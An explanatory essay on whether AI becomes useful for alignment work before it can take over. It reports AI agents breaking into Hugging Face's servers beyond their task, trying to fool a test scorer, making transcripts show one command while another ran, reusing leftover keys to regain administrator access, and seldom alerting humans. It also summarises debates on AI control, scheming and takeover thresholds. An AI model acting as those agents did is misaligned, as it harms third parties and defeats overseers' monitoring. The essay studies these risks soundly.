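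A rough calculation shows how much defenders could change. If every step had the same chance of success *p*, and a single failure ended the attack, then finishing three times in ten would mean

$$p^{32} = 0.3, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.963.$$

An attack ten times as long would then succeed only about six times in a million. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake and try again, so their chances are far better. But they can't keep trying if somebody notices the first mistake and locks them out.

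AISI's simulation didn't include that kind of opposition. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that it had explicitly directed the model to attack, given it network access, and observed it against vulnerable networks. By the time of the later results, AISI was building harder tests with active defences. The simulations are good evidence that an AI can carry out a long attack under instructions, but they don't test whether it would attack unprompted or whether it could beat people trying to stop it.

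An AI that escaped would also have to keep itself running. AISI's RepliBench tests the necessary skills, such as obtaining computing power, in controlled conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

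RepliBench is better at ruling out replication than at showing it is possible. A model that can't do all the separate tasks probably can't replicate, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could combine them to replicate. AISI's published results for five leading models also date from the third quarter of 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since.

### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

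In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, and it disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, and many appear to have been impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

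While looking for ways to cheat, about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report instead emphasises the search for solutions. The two motives often overlapped. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined near the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of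 earlier attempts. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no larger plan for power. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating.

The agents' cooperation may matter more for takeover than the break-in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks, and some crashed their own runs, to gather information that only other agents could use. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it ran for a very long time. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert humans, and none of those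 agents did.

Seven hundred human burglars would almost certainly have included an informer. But the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people, so their silence is better evidence that AIs will cooperate than that they can keep up a conspiracy. The evidence is also weaker because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

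Some of what the agents did would be useful for capturing an AI company. They found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind after breaking into an OpenAI system, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Neither model is known to have tried to shape the training of a successor.

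Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to stop this sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced it to agents in an earlier run of the same test but advised that the run didn't have to stop. After a more serious compromise came to light on July 5, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some repairs. It restarted the tests two days later, before the leaders in charge of incident response understood how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and later paused some of its training.

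In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and a scheming model might try to get round them, but the result suggests that the same model can behave very differently in different settings.

Like OpenAI, AISI lost control of a test that month. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action by agents against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI had also disabled some safety filters and given the agents open access to the internet.

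Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. Her figure doesn't mean that AIs have half the abilities they need to take over. The agents didn't have to produce anything physical, fool people who already suspected them or defeat an armed opponent. They also depended on OpenAI to keep them running. Many stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and the attack lost its main coordinators. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, one agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

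## Does the useful level come before the dangerous one?

Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model did badly when researchers gave it an open research question. So a model can be good at breaking into computers but bad at choosing experiments. Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous depends on how such skills develop, but it is easier to start by treating each system as if it had a single level of capability.

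### Two thresholds and a speed

Let U be the usefulness threshold and T the takeover threshold. A useful window exists if U is below T. If AI reaches U and keeps improving at a steady speed v, the window lasts

$$\frac{T-U}{v}.$$

Capability has no natural unit, so let one unit be the amount AI improves in a month at its current pace. If T is 12 units above U, alignment researchers have a year at that pace. If AI triples the pace, they have four months. If progress stops just above U, as in the local-maximum scenario, the formula sets no limit on their time.

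But stronger defences raise T, and growing dependence on AI lowers it. If T rises at speed h, the window lasts (T − U)/(v − h), as long as v is greater than h. If AI improves by one unit a month and defenders raise T by half a unit a month, the one-year window becomes two years, and if they raise T by a full unit a month, the window never closes.

The speed h can also be negative, so a plateau in AI capability protects people only if they also keep up their defences. Suppose AI has stopped improving, but T falls by a quarter of a unit each month as people rely on it more. After 48 months the AI can take over, although it is no more capable than it was at the start.

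### Why a single scale misleads

On a single scale, an AI that can do a harder task can also do every easier one. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?* called it trivially true that a truly dangerous AI would also be smart enough to solve alignment. If so, U can't be higher than T. But the claim is about intelligence, and people might not be able to get the AI to use it for them.

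The claim could also fail for an AI with uneven capabilities. When another commenter raised this possibility, the first conceded that "trivially" was too strong, but still thought the claim overwhelmingly likely to be true. Suppose a takeover requires a score of 8 for hacking, useful alignment research requires a score of 6 for judgement, and an AI starts at 2 for both. If its hacking improves by two points a year and its judgement by one, it becomes dangerous after three years and useful after four. If both improve by 1.5 points a year, it becomes useful after two years and eight months, and dangerous after four years. The combined improvement is three points a year in both cases, but only the second AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

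Companies may well build the first kind by default, because hacking is easy to score (an attacker either gets in or doesn't) and research judgement is not. But a takeover also requires skills that are hard to score, such as planning against people who adapt. An AI also can't practise a real takeover thousands of times, so it might become very good at hacking long before it could take control.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says it is unlikely but possible that AI could take over before it can do all safety work. Takeover and safety work don't require the same skills. He suggests making AI extremely superhuman at a few narrow skills needed for safety research, such as mathematical proof, while avoiding superhuman skills that don't help much. The gain from each skill would be limited because another skill would soon become the bottleneck.

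Usefulness also depends on the job. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help people coordinate before it can help with alignment research, for example by finding deals both sides want and ways to make their promises credible. An AI still below U could then help people slow progress, leaving more time once AI reaches U.

### The case for helpers first

Alexander's argument about working conditions is a reason to expect AI to reach the useful level before the dangerous one, even if preventing a takeover is just as hard as carrying one out. AI helpers can work openly, while a hostile AI has to hide. Helpers should therefore get further with the same ability, just as a chemist with a laboratory and colleagues will get further than an equally good one working in secret.

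*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* describes three ways people might get useful work out of AIs they haven't fully aligned. The AIs might answer questions without having goals of their own. They might have goals that match people's only in familiar situations, so people could use them only in those situations. Or they might have the wrong goals but be so much weaker than people that they would cooperate under threat or in exchange for something.

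The helpers might not have to solve alignment. Alexander hopes that millions of AIs, each as smart as Einstein, could solve it in centuries of subjective time, but he also describes more modest help. People could learn from each generation's failures and fix enough of them for the next generation, or the failures could alarm everyone into slowing down. If AIs warned that some virus could become a superpathogen, millions of other AIs could work on vaccines before a hostile AI could use the virus. The vaccines would raise T, and slowing down would reduce v.

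More recent optimists also rely on gradual progress. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Garriga-Alonso, also quoted there, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because new models need too much capital for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. This is a good argument against an AI secretly inventing a decisive weapon, but it is less reassuring about an AI that captures a leading company, which already has the capital.

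### Six assumptions

Alexander names six assumptions that separate optimists from pessimists, including how easy superweapons are to invent. If inventing deadly nanotechnology takes only slightly more than human genius, T may be very close to U. If such technology is impossible, he expects that people would only have to worry about something more like a slave revolt. He also describes a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann secretly trains a second AI to design nanomachines. The first AI's own abilities would then be a poor guide to the danger, because it could build a tool to make up for what it lacked.

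They also disagree about whether AIs would side with one another or with humans. Alexander imagines a cake-making robot that secretly wants to make sugar crystals. It could team up with a steak-making robot that wants protein crystals, or it could offer to show people what had gone wrong with its motives in return for a million dollars to spend on sugar crystals. He thought a revolt by millions of AIs would take a lot of discussion, which people could notice. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to be less confident of this, because hundreds of agents cooperated and OpenAI was slow to realise how much they were communicating. But those agents all wanted to pass the same kind of test, so the attack is weak evidence about AIs with conflicting goals.

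An AI is coherent if it consistently pursues a goal instead of acting on a collection of habits. Alexander expects people to muddle through if AIs become highly coherent only at something like an IQ of 1000, and expects everyone to die if it happens at 150. A highly coherent AI at 150 could already be pretending to help when people start to rely on it. He thinks coherence will probably grow gradually, and notes that GPT became much smarter than he would have expected of something with so little coherence.

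Another assumption is about how much easier it is to check a solution to alignment than to find one. It took Newton to invent calculus, but many people can use it and confirm that it works. An AI's solution to alignment might be harder to check. For example, it might be a string of meaningless characters that the AI promises will make the next AI safe when used as a prompt. A pessimistic friend reminded Alexander that Newton's theory of gravity also seemed correct, and that it took Einstein to find the flaw.

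Alexander's fifth assumption is about how quickly AI improves. If one training run in a thousand produces a strategic planner, AI might jump from an IQ of 90 to 1000, with hardly any time to use the AIs in between as helpers. His last assumption is about how people react when they catch an AI that was only pretending to be aligned. They might suspect all their other AIs, or they might decide that one cake-making robot had gone mad and the rest were fine. OpenAI's response to its agents' break-ins in 2026 included some of both, since it quickly restarted the tests but later paused some training.

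Coherence and checking have little to do with whether U comes before T. They matter because AI helpers that arrive in time may still be hostile or wrong, so optimists could be right that there is a window but expect too much from it.

### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot has two conditions. The best AIs must be capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to work on it. And disempowering humanity must not be an option for them, given the defences in place. The definition doesn't depend on the AIs' motives, so a hostile AI can be in the sweet spot if it has no realistic way to act on its hostility.

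He describes a strategy in five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better defences.
2. Stay there as long as possible.
3. Find out how to get the AIs to use the abilities that safety work requires.
4. Do a huge amount of safety work with them.
5. Hope that things are a lot better afterwards.

AI can help create and widen the sweet spot. It might make computers much harder to break into by proving that their code is secure, watch for AIs that have escaped, detect attempts to manipulate people, or help develop fast, cheap tests for new diseases. All of these would raise T. They may also make AI more useful for safety before it can do good alignment research.

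Carlsmith isn't sure there will be a sweet spot. AI might already be able to disempower humanity by the time it can help this much with alignment, or progress might be so fast that people have no time to use the window. They might also have time but fail to get good work out of the AIs, or not know whether they are in the sweet spot. It would be hard to find out by experiment, because an AI that could take over might do so during the test.

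He also considers the sweet spot much scarier than earlier levels. People's defences might be the only thing stopping an AI at that level from taking over, and the AI could probably greatly speed up capabilities research if someone used it for that.

Carlsmith calls the range of capability above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger there is greater if a few AIs could take over without much coordination, or if they have many possible methods, because an AI's scruples would then have to rule out every one of them. An easy takeover might also tempt an AI with only modest ambitions. Carlsmith expects that defences alone won't be enough against superintelligent agents, so anyone who wants to build such agents will have to enter the spicy zone. AI could still help with safety there, but only if people had made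 enough progress on its motives.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that there won't be a distinct period between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. If he is right, T may be falling just as AI reaches U, because companies will be giving these agents access to more and more systems. He also expects safety to require many imperfect layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure work, so he doesn't think an AI scientist could achieve it with one brilliant idea.

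### Rogero's case against a window

In *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, Joe Rogero (2025) criticised Greenblatt's thought experiment about AIs that outdo top human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. These imagined AIs are also aligned well enough to try hard at tasks that people can't easily check. Rogero is about 60% confident that such abilities, together with the speed and wide use of modern AI, could be enough for takeover. His main argument, though, is about whether the AIs would want to rebel.

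All human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities. An AI can't ask a person about every trade-off because there are too many, and if people tell it to ask only about the substantial ones, it has to decide which ones are substantial. To do this well, it must be good at understanding and reconciling competing values. Rogero argues that it would probably be good at understanding its own values too, especially after the equivalent of years spent studying what motivates AIs. It would then notice that it isn't fully aligned with human values. He is more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment for people would be smart enough to wonder why it should solve it for them.

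He doesn't think weaker AIs would avoid the problem. Quoting a colleague, he gives four possible results of using slightly superhuman AIs for alignment research. The AIs might admit that they are stumped, visibly make no progress, be confidently wrong and lead people into disaster, or realise that helping isn't in their interest and try to subvert the work.

One commenter asked about Agent-3, an AI in *AI 2027* that is misaligned but doesn't plot against its developers. Rogero guessed that Agent-3 isn't coherent or aware enough of its own goals to notice that it has a reason to scheme. He doesn't consider it a counterexample, because it also fails to align Agent-4. It seems to him like one of the confidently wrong AIs.

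Rogero accepts that there might be some level at which AI could solve alignment but couldn't defeat humanity or design a successor that could. He thinks this target would be too small to hit safely with current tools, and that leading companies would race past it anyway. He doesn't expect partial alignment to help much. In his series *Against Muddling Through*, he also claims that goodness is harder to achieve than competence, and that progress on alignment doesn't make up for higher capabilities.

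Simon Lermen, another commenter, compared alignment to an excavation. If there is only sand, a large enough workforce will eventually clear it. Lermen thinks it more likely that there is bedrock under the sand, meaning fundamental problems that only genius-level breakthroughs can solve. AI would then have to be much more capable to help with the hardest part, so U would be higher and the window smaller. The agents that reduced ten known failures in August 2026 were clearing sand. They could do that with or without bedrock underneath, so their success doesn't show whether Lermen is right.

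### Yudkowsky and Soares on racing ahead

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the current way of building AI a dead end for alignment, even if it works perfectly well for capabilities. They make this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers grow AI systems with almost no understanding of what happens inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could in principle build an aligned superintelligence, but only with different tools and a much better understanding of what it was doing.

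They also argue that researchers already have enough to study for decades, because nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, or why other models have cheated and tried to hide it. In their view, if a company really built AI so that people could study alignment in practice, it has achieved that goal and can stop.

This is a good answer to people who want more powerful AI to study, but a weaker one to people who want AI to do the research, since decades of unanswered questions are also a reason to want more researchers. For people who want that help, it matters more whether an AI that could answer the questions would be safe to use.

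Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that an AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and even a limited connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. For example, it could email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins and persuade or bribe someone to mix the products, as a first step towards nanotechnology. This argument doesn't settle whether an AI needs powers that high to be useful for alignment research.

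### The replies from Redwood Research

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Rogero that he usually imagines misaligned AIs knowing they are misaligned, and people getting useful work out of them anyway. This is the idea behind *AI control*, which uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to.

In his reply, Shlegeris distinguishes wanting to take over from being able to. Rogero gives only a 2% chance that companies will find and stay at a level where AI can solve alignment but won't notice and act on its own misalignment. This doesn't estimate the chance that U is below T, because an AI could be fully aware of its motives and still be unable to take over. Rogero answered that he doesn't expect control to hold, because he suspects that an AI able to solve alignment could also break free and kill everyone. He left the detailed argument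 for later. This suspicion matters more to the order of U and T than the argument about self-knowledge does.

Greenblatt conceded that AIs like those in his thought experiment would pose a serious threat and would be hard to control while people used them productively. He agreed that they would often come to understand their own motives well. He also thought they could probably take over without becoming more capable if people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures and let industry expand for several years. In the formula, T would fall to their level.

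Greenblatt asked why Rogero assumed that such AIs would have misaligned goals. Rogero replied that the premise required it, because people who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt answered that it may be much easier to align an AI that is only just capable enough for handoff than one that is wildly superhuman, and that the first could then work on aligning the second. His thought experiment was about aligned AIs, not misaligned ones under control.

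Rogero wasn't convinced that the first problem is easier, because nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong. Greenblatt thinks AIs at this level are reasonably likely not to scheme, even after they understand their options better, and that dedicated effort could improve the odds. He doesn't claim that the default path is safe, or even that a serious effort by the leading company would make it safe.

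His most important concession is that if people left all safety work to AIs, those AIs would be able to take over, "almost by definition". T depends on people's defences, and after handoff people no longer check the AIs' work or make the main decisions. So no AI can do all the safety work while remaining too weak to rebel, and any useful window must be one in which AIs do only part of that work.

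Greenblatt thinks partial help could still be substantial. People could keep weaker AIs under control and use them to put far more labour into aligning the AI they later hand off to. In his Redwood essay, he also describes mixtures of trust and control, in which people might rely on an AI for some tasks while checking it closely on others. None of this requires the weaker AI to solve alignment for a superintelligence.

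He admits that his hope also depends partly on believing that a very large amount of human work would be enough to align the AI at handoff. If so, AIs that multiply human effort would help reach a solution. If Lermen is right about the bedrock, they may only get through the easier problems faster. Greenblatt mentions two other uses for AI labour, buying more time and making humans smarter, though Rogero pointed out that neither seems to need AI. Rogero doesn't think such benefits would justify letting AI companies continue, but might accept narrow AIs for improving human intelligence if a treaty could allow them without large loopholes.

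### What counts as solving alignment

Rogero and Greenblatt had been using "align" differently, which became clear near the end of the exchange. Rogero meant that an AI fully shares human values and would still do so after thinking hard about them. He referred to humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Greenblatt meant that an AI robustly pursues the intended aims in practice when people leave safety research and the wider situation to it. Such an AI must not scheme, must really try to do well at tasks nobody can check, must accept correction, and must not turn against people as it learns more about itself, but it doesn't need a perfect understanding of human values.

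These definitions put U at very different levels. If "helping with alignment" means working out how to give a superintelligence humanity's values, U may be so high that any AI above it could also take over. If it means helping people align an AI that is somewhat more capable than top human experts, U could be much lower. The 2026 experiments suggest that AI can already do a little of that work, at least where people have defined the problem and a way to score the results. Carlsmith's series on solving alignment aims at full-blown superintelligence, but he wants AI to help long before anyone reaches that target. He can therefore agree with Rogero that the final problem is very hard and still expect a period when AI can help but can't yet take over.

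The dispute would continue even if both sides agreed on a definition. Rogero thinks that partial alignment makes more capable AI almost no safer until people have very nearly solved the whole problem. Greenblatt thinks that an AI can be safe enough for handoff without sharing human values completely. If Rogero is right, weaker AIs can help only with partial alignment, which isn't worth achieving.

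In the story of the six quiet years, people can't leave everything to the fifty thousand copies and wait for the answer. They have to keep control of the copies, judge their work and avoid depending on them so heavily that T falls. When AI starts improving again, the developers may have better methods for aligning the system at handoff, but that system will still be in the spicy zone, where it could take over if those methods failed.

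AI progress could also plateau at a level that is already dangerous. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040: Plan A* would pause AI in the mid-2030s at a level they call "top-expert-dominating AI", which is close to the level in Greenblatt's thought experiment. Greenblatt thinks AIs of that kind could probably take over if people deployed them widely for several years and assumed they were aligned, even if nobody built anything smarter.

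## When AI-driven progress speeds up and when it stalls

The formula for the useful window treats the speed of progress, v, as known. But once AI does much of the research that improves AI, each improvement changes how soon the next one arrives. Progress could speed up until the window closes within months, or slow down so much that it stays open for decades. Economists model this with two short equations.

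### The growth model

If a company's AIs do all of its research while its stock of chips stays the same, they can improve only the software, meaning everything apart from the chips, including training methods and data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count software as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking. Each doubling gives the company more research capacity for the next. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling also takes more work than the one before.

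Eth and Davidson start with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the chips can run two copies. If the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, progress speeds up. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two copies write in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before it.

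To turn this into an equation, let S be the level of the software and R the total amount of research the company has done so far. The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. In suitable units,

$$S = R^r.$$

The AIs do all the research, so its pace is proportional to S:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = S.$$

To double S, the AIs have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the company has twice the capacity to do it. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

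$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

If r is 1.25, the factor is 0.87. When the first doubling takes a month, the second takes about 26 days and the third about 23. The whole endless series adds up to

$$1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.87} \approx 7.7$$

months, so on paper the company gets infinitely many doublings in less than eight months. No real company could, because there must be some limit to what software can do with a given set of chips, and r has to fall as the AIs approach it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect that limit just above human ability. The first AIs that can do all the research will probably have needed far more computation to learn than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that there is a lot left to improve.

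If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The first takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is roughly a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
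|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Suppose T is ten software doublings above U, and two companies start with the same AI and chips but differ only in r. The company with an r of 1.25 would have a useful window of less than six months, while the one with an r of 0.7 would have four and a half years.

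The one-month first doubling is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software was doubling about every six months, and suggested that full automation might cut this to a month or two, since the chips that trained a system could run millions of copies of it. But the first of these AIs might think slowly. If an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. The times in the table would then be proportionally longer.

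An r below 1 doesn't stop progress. At r = 0.7, S eventually grows roughly as time to the power 7/3, so it will pass any level, including T. A true plateau requires something that the equations leave out. The AIs might have reached a ceiling, or they might lack an idea that more research of the same kind won't produce.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a type of software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for image recognition and got a median of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collect its central estimates for other fields, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem.

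Eth and Davidson think these figures miss a lot of progress, because they leave out most of the improvements developers make to a model after its main training and don't fully count abilities that older models lacked altogether. Including these, they estimate r at about 1 to 4. But companies were also buying more and more chips over the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have depended on that. For a company that can't add chips, they lower their best guess to about 0.5 to 2. In the table, the ends of that range correspond to 85 years and just over three months.

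Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for Epoch AI and trust them even less. Their central estimates of r for image recognition, language models and AIs that learn by trial and error are all above 1, but so uncertain that r could easily be below 1. They measured research on language models by counting papers in that field, which leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a design feature that came from image recognition. Counting a single AI company's staff and computing power leaves out what the company learns from universities.

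They also doubt that the equation still works when research grows this fast. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

For a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year (in natural logarithms, so it roughly tripled), computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, which is roughly its share of research spending. Those figures give

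$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

The estimate from OpenAI's data is close to 1, but OpenAI's computing power was growing along with its staff. If AI multiplies the researchers while the chips stay the same, only a third of the input grows. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula, doubling the researchers then increases research output by just 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, and all of them fall below 1. The OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.32, at which each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

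Eth and Davidson anticipate this objection and reply that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. AIs could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or learn what they need from a smaller one. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are informative enough. If every doubling in efficiency also halved the computing power needed for a useful experiment, the supply of experiments would keep up with the number of researchers, and dividing by three would be wrong. If researchers can trust an idea only after testing it on a model as large as the best existing ones, dividing by three is about right, or even too small a correction. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different amounts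 of computing power and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though a full test would need as many chips as the largest companies use.

### Chips, training time and data

Experiments already take up most of the computing power that AI companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. The paper also reports inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

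Training also takes time. Its longest phase can occupy a large data centre for months, and a company can't use the next generation of AI researchers until it has trained them. Eth and Davidson answer that the company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to about 20 days, and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful. They expect training times to delay an explosion in software progress but not prevent it. This approach works only as long as each efficiency gain is big enough to both shorten training and improve the model.

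Some new methods may not help at all until the company has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which A is the efficiency of the methods, T is the computing power for training, and capability C is

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T.$$

While A is smaller than T, better methods make better AI. Once A is larger than T, capability stays at T² however good the methods get. The simple growth model can't produce this kind of plateau, which ends when the company gets more chips. There is evidence that past improvements helped large models more than small ones. But companies have been buying chips so fast that they had little reason to look for methods that don't need more of them, and a company that couldn't buy more would start looking.

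AI might also speed up only part of the work. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI keeps making only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half, by Amdahl's law. Some software also has little room to improve. A program that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in "growth spurts" as AI works through the parts it is good at. During a spurt, people may find it hard to tell whether the acceleration will last.

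Good training data may run out as well. Some researchers credit data with most of the progress that others attribute to better algorithms. Companies can filter their training text more carefully, but that helps only once. They can probably keep making new practice tasks, and AI could do some of that work. Progress on skills that depend on the physical world is harder to speed up, because someone has to build the equipment and wait for the results.

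In reality the stock of chips grows, because AI companies earn more as their models improve and spend the money on more chips. The total capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one in software. It needs power and buildings, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It also needs an economy large enough to pay for the expansion.

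### How strong the feedback is now

Even if AI does all the research, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because improvements may become harder to find faster than the AIs get better at finding them. This is the case where r is below 1 in the growth model. Cunningham and colleagues use it to rebut the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

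AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they work out a more general condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

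- r, which they put at about 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year;
- g, the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index;
- the number of points that AI gains when the natural logarithm of software efficiency rises by 1, which is about 6.5.

So g has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. The threshold would have been met only if the 16 points had made research about ten times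 as productive.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the staff who reported it were describing Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the comparison. In a METR survey from May 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, the same calculation gives about 4% per point. Research also needs inputs other than labour, so it speeds up less than the researchers' own work does.

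But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no gain and the last eight had brought all of it, each recent point would be worth 19% with the fourfold figure, and the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. With the twofold figure, each would be worth 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. But the companies' own tests also show models failing at complex debugging while they beat humans at well-defined optimisation problems.

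The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, and it provides almost no information about next year. Forecasts for the years ahead also varied. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power (chips multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's forecast is compatible with the two lower ones, because AI might do all of the research without making it much faster.

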